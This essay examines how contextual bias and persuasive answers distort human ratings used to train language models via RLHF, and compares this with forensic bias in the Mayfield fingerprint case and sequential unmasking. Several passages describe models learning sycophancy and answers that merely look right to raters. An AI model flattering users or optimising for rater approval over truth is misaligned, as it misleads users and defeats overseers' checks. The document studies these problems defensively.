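# Protecting Human Raters of AI from Contextual Bias and Persuasion

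## How human ratings train a model, and how context distorts judgment

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and check those models partly using the opinions of people called raters. A typical rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and thousands of these choices shape how the model behaves. Irrelevant information or a persuasive enough answer can lead even careful raters to misjudge. Forensic examiners are vulnerable to similar errors, so some forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking, a procedure in which an examiner records a judgment of the evidence before seeing anything that might bias it. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on people who rate AI, so any lesson drawn from forensics is an inference. The strength of that inference depends first on how a rater's error gets into a model.

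### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers usually use human ratings to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model until it can follow a user's instructions. Raters then compare pairs of outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers to questions. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single score for each question and answer. Finally, the original model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

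Developers use a reward model because human time is expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions. The reward model supplied feedback on the rest. Each human judgment, including any mistake in it, therefore affects many outputs that no person ever sees.

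Much of what a rater thinks never reaches the model. Raters often use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight points. But Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. Lambert also warns that the winning answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

### The arithmetic of a persuasive answer

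To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. This quantity is large for any comparison where the model scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one.

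Nothing in the formula records why a rater chose as they did. Suppose that raters respond partly to quality and partly to some feature s that adds nothing to quality, such as a confident tone. The chance of a win then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) + β(s_A − s_B))

Here r is an answer's true quality, s is how much of the persuasive feature it has, and β is how strongly that feature moves raters. For example, suppose β = 0.8, a good, plain answer A has r_A = 1 and s_A = 0, and a worse but persuasive answer B has r_B = 0 and s_B = 2. A gains 1 from its higher quality but loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to B's persuasiveness, for a net difference of −0.6. Since σ(−0.6) is about 0.35, raters choose the better answer in only 35% of comparisons, compared with 73% if they were unbiased.

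Collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The developer sees only the choices, and the score difference that best fits them is −0.6, which puts B ahead. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the uncertainty in A's estimated win rate from about nine percentage points either way to less than one, but the estimate settles on 35%.

Random error is much less harmful. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater chooses at random. For the same pair of answers without the persuasive feature, that assumption lowers A's win rate from 73% to 71%. If half of all choices were random, A would still win about 62% of the time. Random choices move every win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the right order can still be recovered with enough labels.

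Several features are known to act as s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including raters finding longer answers more helpful and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. Lambert adds formatting habits, the opening words of an answer (which can count for far too much) and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with their beliefs at the expense of truth. Length and formatting are easier to detect and correct during training than sycophancy. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these outputs make them less sceptical and more reliant on the system.

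*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that collecting more comparisons does not cure sycophancy. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, which removes every error due to a small sample. It considers questions in which the user has revealed a false belief, and compares answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores the endorsing answers higher on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing them are positive. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an answer is chosen and the chance that it is not.) Raters could therefore prefer the endorsing answer in most pairs without giving endorsing answers a higher average score, because a few strong preferences for the correcting answer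 can outweigh many slight preferences for the endorsing one. This means that a count of how often a feature fools people is not quite the right measure of the damage.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The corrections scored higher on most questions, so this is only a partial failure of the method.

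The last step of training can then enlarge a small bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give an invented example in which raters would split evenly between two answers, but something about their working conditions shifts a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points. The overall split moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score difference moves from 0 to about 0.12. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 for an illustrative λ of 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress changes what raters reward, but they present this as a hypothesis to test and have no measurements from real raters.

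Their arithmetic also suggests that a large workforce may not cancel out its own errors, because raters often work in clusters, for the same contractor and under the same instructions. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and judgments within a cluster correlate at a modest 0.1, their ratings carry about as much statistical information as those of 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure precisely, but does not cause it.

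In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random rather than systematic: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the rating interface does not push them in some direction. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet all three, but value-laden questions often do not. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This does not prove that the remaining raters were right, but it does show that a good share of the verdicts depended on raters whose own judgments were inconsistent.

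### Kinds of bias, and what a rater needs to know

Davies and Roy-Stang, who write about how errors of judgment affect AI safety work, describe behavioural biases as reliable patterns of suboptimal or irrational decision making. Because a bias is reliable, unlike a slip, averaging ratings does not remove it.

Contextual bias is a change in a judgment caused by information that should have no bearing on it. For example, a fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may declare a match between marks that would otherwise have seemed inconclusive. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. A rater who likes an answer may look up the facts it got right and skim the rest. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily and neglect evidence against it, as when a rater stops looking for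 errors because an AI assistant reported none. In practice, these biases overlap. A machine's verdict can be the irrelevant information that leads a rater to form a belief, and that belief then biases the rater's search for evidence.

The definition of contextual bias refers to information that "should have no bearing", and which information that is depends on the question. Information is task-relevant if an examiner or rater needs it to answer the question, and task-irrelevant otherwise. A fingerprint examiner needs to know what surface the mark came from, because a curved or rough surface distorts the ridges. A suspect's confession is irrelevant to the examiner, even if it is true and decides the trial, because it contains no information about the ridges. Similarly, a rater checking a summary for accuracy needs the document it summarises, but does not need to know which company built the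 model or which answer the previous rater liked.

Other cases are harder to classify. If a user writes, "I think the answer is X," that belief is relevant to whether a reply is tactful but not to whether it is true, and raters who give one overall preference are judging both at once. The word "helpful" is also ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The developer has to decide what raters should judge before anyone can say which information is irrelevant.

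Another difference between forensic work and AI rating limits which remedies can be borrowed. A laboratory can withhold a confession from a fingerprint examiner because the confession is separate from the fingerprint. But a confident tone is part of the answer the rater has to judge, so a procedure could at most delay showing the rater that answer.

There is less evidence than one might expect that ordinary context effects influence AI raters. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biases that psychologists have documented over decades. Adding an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer, a starting number pulls later estimates towards it (anchoring), and people stop searching once they find something good enough. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adds framing, where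 the wording of the same facts changes the choice. The workshop's organisers hold that such biases distort the feedback used to train AI systems, but they acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. They are very likely right that the feedback is affected, but the size of the effect on any particular rating task is mostly unknown.

### Judging answers that the rater cannot check

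Bias probably does the most harm when raters have no independent way to find the truth. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes tasks that are merely hard to define from tasks that are hard to supervise. It is hard to write a rule for spotting a bus in a photograph, but anyone can tell whether the answer is correct. In contrast, there are no clear criteria for deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI system's safety, and human judgment of this is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct.

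Training makes this worse, they argue, because it selects for answers that reviewers approve of. The errors that remain are increasingly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Experimenters have tested whether ordinary RLHF already produces misleading models in this way. Whether or not it does, the cases to watch are the questions that the model answers incorrectly (model-wrong items), because a rater who simply follows the model does no damage on the questions it gets right.

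Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge the work of models more capable than they are. The best known is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, a judge (a person or another model) decides which side is right, and training rewards the winner. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, the method assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood, so each side will expose the other's errors. To test whether the opposition helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no reply. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

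The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wants outside researchers to treat the whole subject as a design problem. Its agenda is part of The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million. AISI's *Cognitive Science* assumes that raters have limited attention, faulty reasoning, moral blind spots and systematic biases. It also assumes that the model under training has more information than the raters or any AI assistants helping them, and that its outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory discover, even if the raters cannot see it at the time. The problem is how a developer should arrange the rating under those conditions so that the model ends up producing good outputs rather than outputs that merely look good. AISI calls this mechanism design, a term from economics for choosing the rules of an interaction so that imperfect participants still reach a good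 result.

Under this framing, the remedy is to change the procedure rather than to tell raters to try harder. AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings, pool the ratings of several people, let raters talk before they decide, or give them more time, which might produce better labels but fewer of them. It also asks whether people ignore AI assistants or follow them slavishly. The institute observes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Such signals could mislead raters, though, because persuasive wrong answers also have a convincing tone and sound confident. These questions are all open, and the agenda reports no results on them. None of its eight examples on systematic error concerns the order in which a rater receives information, though the general question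 is broad enough to include it.

Three members of the institute's circle of authors on these topics, Voudouris, Irving and Summerfield, went on to make the broader case with two colleagues. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that human judgments enter at every stage of training and oversight, and that researchers have barely examined their cognitive and social properties. They name five places where human supervision runs into trouble:

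- people's judgments are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- people can pay attention to only so much, and get through only so much work (their throughput)
- people struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise
- people often know too little about a subject to check the answer

Controlling what raters see, and when, is meant to reduce biased judgement. It would not resolve disagreements over values, since two unbiased raters can still want different things. It would probably slow raters down, because forming an independent view takes time. It also offers limited help when raters lack expertise, because writing down an answer before seeing the model's protects that answer from influence but does little good if the answer was a guess.

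## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the experiments on forensic examiners

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners had wrongly matched one of his fingerprints to a print from a terrorist attack in Madrid. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, traced the mistake almost ridge by ridge in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). It could do this because the Spanish police had by then found the person who left the print, whereas people who study expert error seldom know the correct answer.

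### How the FBI matched the wrong man

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent images of two usable fingerprints from the bag to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features on one of the prints and ran a computer search of the FBI's databases, which together held the prints of over 47 million people. The program lists up to 20 of the closest candidates in each database, and an examiner decides whether any of them match. Mayfield, whose prints were on file because of an arrest as a teenager, ranked fourth on one of the lists.

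FBI examiners worked in four steps. They analysed the crime-scene print by itself, compared it with a suspect's print, evaluated whether the two came from the same finger, and asked a second examiner to verify any match. Much of the comparison relies on "points", the places where a ridge ends or splits in two.

Green compared the prints on March 16 and concluded that Mayfield's left index finger had made the mark. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, viewed the two images on screen and said the comparison looked good. Three days later John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract, verified the match. By that evening, FBI agents were watching Mayfield around the clock.

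On April 13 the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the same prints with a negative result. Two days later its examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert checking the FBI's work, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, word came from Spain that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

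### How the suspect's print changed the reading of the evidence

The error was partly bad luck, because the two men's fingerprints were very similar. As many as ten points on Mayfield's print were arranged much like those on Daoud's, with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no report of two people's prints sharing more than eight or nine such points.

The computer search made such a coincidence far more likely. It finds the closest print in an enormous collection, and when the true source is missing, that print belongs to someone innocent. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, recalled 25 to 30 false identifications in that time, all but one of which began with a computer search. AI raters may face a similar problem if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training also selects answers because they look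 right.

But the resemblance accounts for only ten of the fifteen points on Green's chart. The other five do not match anything on Daoud's finger. Those spots are blurred or ambiguous in the crime-scene print, and none was among the seven features Green had marked before the search. He apparently saw them only after he had looked at Mayfield's print, where the ridges were clear. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, since the examiner reads a feature into the evidence because the suspect has it, then counts the feature as a reason to think the suspect left the evidence.

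Green's seven original marks are the best proof of bias, because he made them before he had seen any suspect's print. After he saw Mayfield's print, he changed five of them. He turned three splits into ridge endings and one ridge ending into a split, and he moved another point by one ridge. Each change brought the crime-scene print closer to Mayfield's. A comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that four of the five marks had been correct before Green changed them. Green told investigators that he routinely disregarded his first marks when he reached the comparison stage, which no FBI rule forbade. No rule required examiners to record their first reading either, and Green's marks survive only because he had to enter them into the computer.

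The same thing happened with finer details such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. Green eventually cited seven of these in support of the match, and none has a counterpart on Daoud's finger. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots very persuasive, although they appeared in only one impression of Mayfield's finger and were missing from another the army took the same day. The examiners counted small details that agreed as evidence for the match and apparently attributed those that disagreed to distortion.

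A whole corner of the print did not match Mayfield's. Under FBI rules, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out a match, so the examiners explained the corner as a separate touch, perhaps by another person. Yet the ridges flowed smoothly between the corner and the rest of the print, and the corner later matched Daoud's print.

The Inspector General found that when Green made the match, he knew only an identification number and which finger he was looking at. It also found no evidence that the pressure of a terrorism case caused the error. Even so, later accounts often connect the error with Mayfield's religion, since he is a Muslim and the FBI was looking for Islamist terrorists. Green was misled by the suspect's own print, which an examiner needs to do the job. A laboratory can therefore only control when the examiner sees it, and the same is true of the answer that an AI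 rater has to judge. The Inspector General recommended that examiners write down what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's, and the FBI later adopted a linear procedure of this kind.

### Why verification did not catch the error

After the error came to light, the FBI convened a panel of outside experts. Some of them called the verification "tainted" because Massey and Wieners knew Green's conclusion before they looked. The Inspector General was less sure. Massey declined an interview, and the FBI had not required him to write down his reasons, so his thinking is unknown. But he waited for Mayfield's original ink prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion. The Inspector General gave the most weight to the fact that Moses, an outsider with no colleague to contradict, made the same mistake.

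That fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moses, though independent of the FBI, already knew its result when he examined the prints. He later described how eight shared points shifted his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Knowing the result may have influenced him, or the two fingers may have been similar enough to fool a careful examiner who did not know the FBI's result. His error fits both explanations equally well, and the FBI's procedure had no step that could distinguish them.

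The laboratory's usual practice is better evidence that verification was a weak check. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey biased his own review. Examiners said that a verifier almost never declined to confirm a match. Wieners, a unit chief since 2001, had never had to settle such a dispute, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. A verifier who disagreed had to take the matter to a supervisor, who might then have to rule that a colleague was wrong. Two other examiners looked informally at the Mayfield comparison and noticed differences. One of them thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing, and neither took the matter further. Still, knowing the first result does not force anyone to agree with it, since the Spanish laboratory disagreed even though Green had drawn up a chart of his fifteen points for it.

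Suppose, to use invented numbers, that examiners wrongly match a certain kind of print 2% of the time. If two examiners work independently, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases, or one in 2,500. If the second goes along with the first nine times out of ten, both will be wrong in 1.8% of cases, and the check will have removed only a tenth of the errors. Blind verification would remove only the agreement that comes from knowing the first answer. In practice, the rate would stay above 0.04%, because a print that closely resembles another can mislead two people separately.

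In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) uses "bias cascade" for bias that passes from one stage of a case to the next, and "bias snowball" for bias that grows from stage to stage. Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Dror objects that the stages of the legal system are not independent safeguards, because each one influences the others.

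The Mayfield case involved such a loop. Green's match started an investigation, and investigators learned that Mayfield was a Muslim, had contacts with suspected terrorists and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The laboratory knew all this by the time the Spanish objected in April. One examiner conceded that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had lacked that background. The Inspector General concluded that these facts, including Mayfield's religion, probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the match, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners.

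### Covert tests of working examiners

The Mayfield case shows how context can mislead experts but not how often it does. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and two colleagues turned the story of the error into an experiment, reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006). They recruited five fingerprint examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the following 12 months without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a clear match in 2000. Two other experts, who were unaware of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

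A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had their usual equipment and as much time as they wanted, and their instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again found a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The context pushed these four away from a true match, whereas Green had made a false match under the influence of Mayfield's print.

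Dror and Charlton published a second study the same year that used more ordinary context. They gave six experienced examiners eight pairs of prints each, again from the examiners' own past cases. The biasing information was either that the suspect had confessed, which implies a match, or that the suspect had a verified alibi, which implies no match. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025).

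In a 2012 study by Dror and three colleagues, the examiners' task was closer to that of a rater who sees a machine's opinion. The researchers ran computer searches on fingerprints and shuffled the lists of candidates before examiners saw them. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Because the order was random, the prints cannot explain the difference. This makes the study better evidence than the two from 2006, which compared examiners' decisions with those they had made years before.

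DNA analysis is reputed to be more objective, but a sample that mixes several people's DNA requires interpretation. In a real rape case, the original analysts concluded that a particular man could not be ruled out as a contributor to such a mixture. They knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others. In 2011 Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case, and only one of them reached the same conclusion.

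### Experiments on face recognition

Two experiments from 2025 tested members of the public, rather than forensic examiners, on faces. This is a drawback for forensic science but perhaps less of one here, since many AI raters are not specialists either.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to compare a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber. In one task, each face had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as most similar to the robber, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores had no effect on whom they accused, and the 110 people who picked someone split almost equally among the three faces.

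The other task replaced the scores with random biographies. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when the robbery took place, and the third had served in the military. This time the information did affect the accusations. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison, and 23% the veteran. The effect on similarity ratings was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance overall. Being in prison was a strong alibi, but it did not lower the second man's ratings or the number of accusations against him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. That is plausible, because only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check.

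Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested how another person's verdict influences face recognition. Their 195 participants watched 36 short videos of people walking down a corridor. After each video, participants read either that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had judged that the next photograph did or did not show the same person, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. The verdicts were right half the time, so they carried no information. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from the average scores.

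| Super-recogniser's supposed verdict | Photograph showed the same person | Photograph showed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 84% | 76% |
| None | 82% | 79% |
| No match | 76% | 83% |

A wrong verdict of "no match" lowered accuracy from 82% to 76%, a statistically significant drop. A wrong verdict of "match" lowered it from 79% to 76%, which could easily be chance. So this experiment gives little support to the worry, raised by critics of the FBI's verification, that a colleague's mistaken match leads people into the same mistake. Participants also gave the verdicts less weight than one might expect, and were right about three times in four even when the supposed expert was wrong.

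### How strong the evidence is

With only five examiners, four changes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many people and none of the extra examiners had changed their minds, nearly a tenth would still have been susceptible, which is serious enough in criminal justice. Their reply assumes that the story caused all four changes, but they had no comparison group that judged old prints again without the story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves for no apparent reason. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time.

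If examiners spontaneously changed their conclusions 10% of the time, four or more out of five would do so only about once in 2,000 attempts. Even at a rate of 30%, this would happen only 3% of the time. The Mayfield story therefore very likely had an effect. But the story was extreme, since it strongly implied that the answer was "no match", and its effect is little evidence of how milder influences would work.

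The 17% from the second study is much less reliable. Six examiners with eight pairs each made 48 judgments, so 17% is at most about eight changes. If examiners change 10% of their judgments anyway, eight or more changes out of 48 would happen by chance about one time in ten. The result is too small to prove by itself that ordinary case information biases fingerprint experts, though people often cite it as proof.

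The problem with the DNA study is that it did not randomly assign analysts to know about the plea bargain. Those who knew had worked on the case, and they may have differed from the other 17 in training, laboratory rules or caution. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, which shows that the mixture was hard to interpret but leaves the effect of the plea bargain unknown.

Some studies found little effect. Hall and Player (2008) gave fingerprint experts a mark with either a murder story or a less emotional forgery story, and the experts' conclusions did not differ reliably. Kerstholt and colleagues (2007) found that expectations did not shift the conclusions of shoeprint examiners. However, Curley and colleagues quote a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko (2019) as finding that 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines demonstrate an influence of confirmation bias. That range is impressive,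 but the number of studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and journals tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Dror also took part in most of the best-known experiments, and he and Kukucka helped to design the remedy that they recommend. More large, randomised studies by people with no stake in the answer would be useful.

A deeper objection is that using context can be sensible. An examiner who believes that the suspect has confessed has good reason to expect the prints to match, and in real cases such information probably makes examiners right more often. Stewart and Kukucka reply that a decision based on the confession adds nothing from the examiner's expertise. A jury that hears about both the confession and the match will then count the same evidence twice. This reply is convincing when someone later combines the judgments, as a jury does. A developer who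 trains a reward model on thousands of ratings also combines judgments, and would gain little from raters who repeat what the model or an earlier rater has told them.

### Why ambiguous evidence matters

Context has the most influence when the evidence is unclear. Before the two fingerprint studies of 2006, Dror's group had found that emotional stories made students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were ambiguous. Stewart and Kukucka list later findings that context had a stronger effect on difficult fingerprints than on easy ones, on distorted or incomplete bite marks than on pristine ones, and on inconclusive lie-detector charts than on conclusive ones.

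The logistic function from the previous section shows why. Let e be the log-odds of declaring a match on the evidence alone and b the push from context, so that:

P(match) = σ(e + b)

With b = 1, an examiner who would otherwise be undecided (e = 0) goes from a 50% to a 73% chance of declaring a match. If the evidence is already strong (e = 4), the same bias raises the chance from 98% to just over 99%. The bias is equally large in both cases, but it changes the decision mainly in the first. Dror makes the related point that bias has more opportunity to affect decisions where examiners have more discretion.

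Much of the Madrid print was open to interpretation. The FBI unit chief who later attributed it to Daoud rated its quality at two or three out of ten. Green could not reliably tell a ridge ending from a split at seven of the ten points that the prints seemed to share.

Curley and colleagues tried to test the role of ambiguity by showing half their participants low-resolution videos. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 78%, but the effect of the supposed verdicts was not significantly larger with the low-resolution videos. This may be because the sharper videos were already hard to judge, so the experiment had no easy condition for comparison.

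If the pattern carries over to AI raters, which is an inference, context would bias them mainly in close comparisons, so a test with mostly easy questions would make them look nearly immune to it.

### Why knowing about bias does not protect an expert

Dave Charlton, who supervised a police fingerprint laboratory in Britain, helped run both fingerprint studies of 2006. When Dror proposed the first one, Charlton was certain that examiners would stand by their decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

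One source of this confidence is the bias blind spot, people's tendency to recognise bias in others more readily than in themselves. *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) lists it among six fallacies identified by Dror. Experts also tend to believe that bias affects only dishonest or incompetent people, that expertise or technology protects them from it, and that they can overcome it by willpower. Someone who holds these beliefs will see no reason to accept a burdensome procedure.

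According to Dror, willpower doesn't prevent bias because expectations shape perception before deliberate judgment begins. Green looked at a smudge and saw a ridge ending, without knowingly misreporting it. He could not have told from the experience that the detail came from Mayfield's print. Dror adds that deliberately trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it, just as trying not to think of something brings it to mind.

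The experiments fit this account, at least as far as instructions go. Dror and colleagues told their five examiners to ignore the background, and four still changed their decisions. Curley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants compared pairs of faces alongside invented answers attributed to a face recognition program. The answers influenced the participants even though the researchers had asked them to disregard the program.

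The evidence on expertise is thinner. Dror argues that experience can increase bias, because experts rely more on expectations and shortcuts. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared forensic experts with novices. In that study, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. Curley and colleagues report that skill at recognising faces did not protect against bias either. But their study was very unlikely to detect a benefit, because only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser and the skill test did not predict overall accuracy in their task.

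Awareness of bias did help once in the Mayfield case, when it led an examiner to hand the work to someone else. After Daoud's prints arrived, Wieners soon became convinced that Daoud had left the mark, but he no longer trusted his own objectivity and kept his opinion to himself. He asked Stephen Meagher, another unit chief, to take part in the re-examination because Meagher had played no role in the original match. Meagher worked through the night with three colleagues, two of whom had backed the first identification, and at first declared the mark unusable. He did not identify it as Daoud's until June.

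## Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories

Michael Wieners noticed his own bias and handed the second examination of the Madrid print to a colleague, but a laboratory cannot count on examiners to do this. Sequential unmasking requires examiners to record what the evidence shows before they see anything that might change how it looks to them, so it works even when they don't notice their own bias. The first version, from 2008, covered only DNA. A 2015 revision, Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), limited how far examiners could revise their first judgments, and an expanded version from 2021 (LSU-E) covers all forensic decisions.

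### Reading a DNA sample before seeing the suspect's profile

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed the original procedure in *Sequential Unmasking*, a letter to a forensic journal. They were worried that DNA analysts often knew the suspect's profile while still interpreting the sample from the crime scene.

Suppose that a sample from a rape case contains DNA from two people. Each person has two genetic variants, called alleles, at each location tested, and at one location the sample shows the alleles numbered 12, 14 and 16. The victim has 12 and 14, so the other person must have 16, either twice or together with 12 or 14. A suspect with 16 and 18 does not fit, because the sample shows no 18. But tests on small or damaged samples sometimes miss an allele, an error called dropout. An analyst who already knows that the suspect has an 18 may decide that the 18 dropped out, or may read a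 faint blip in the data as an 18, and report that the suspect could be the source.

The statistics then become misleading too. If 16 makes up 25% of the alleles in the population, and 12 and 14 make up 10% each, about 16% of people fit the first reading. Once the analyst allows for a missing allele, about 44% of people fit, because anyone with a 16 does. A report that includes the suspect by assuming dropout, but still gives the 16% figure, makes the match look much stronger than it is.

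Under the 2008 procedure, the analyst makes these decisions in a fixed order:

1. The analyst lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it and judges how likely it is that the test missed something. The analyst then records which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and records again which alleles would include or exclude anybody else.
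3. The laboratory calculates how common the people who would be included are in the relevant populations.
4. The analyst sees the suspect's profile and checks it against the record.

In the example, the analyst would have to decide about dropout in the first step. That decision might still be wrong, but the suspect's profile could not have caused the mistake. Krane and colleagues argue that laboratories can work this way because they already do so in "cold hits", where the police have no suspect until they search a database for the profile in the sample.

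The legal scholar William Thompson, who signed the letter, later described the procedure's limits in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011). The procedure may only be feasible where an analyst can list the features of a possible source in advance. Bias can also return in the last step if an analyst who knows about the case has to estimate the chance of dropout for one suspect.

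### Limits on changing a first judgment

The 2008 procedure let analysts change their first reading as often as they liked after seeing the suspect's sample, provided that they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) objected that documenting changes makes bias easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to ban changes, though, because seeing a suspect's print can help an examiner notice a real feature they had overlooked. Their compromise, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), is "linear" because the examiner still works from the evidence to the suspect, but the laboratory limits later revisions.

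They suggest several limits, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add features to their first reading but not remove any. The Mayfield case suggests that the second rule is too weak. That rule would have stopped the FBI's examiner from altering five of the seven points he had first marked, but not from adding the five points that matched nothing on the true source's finger.

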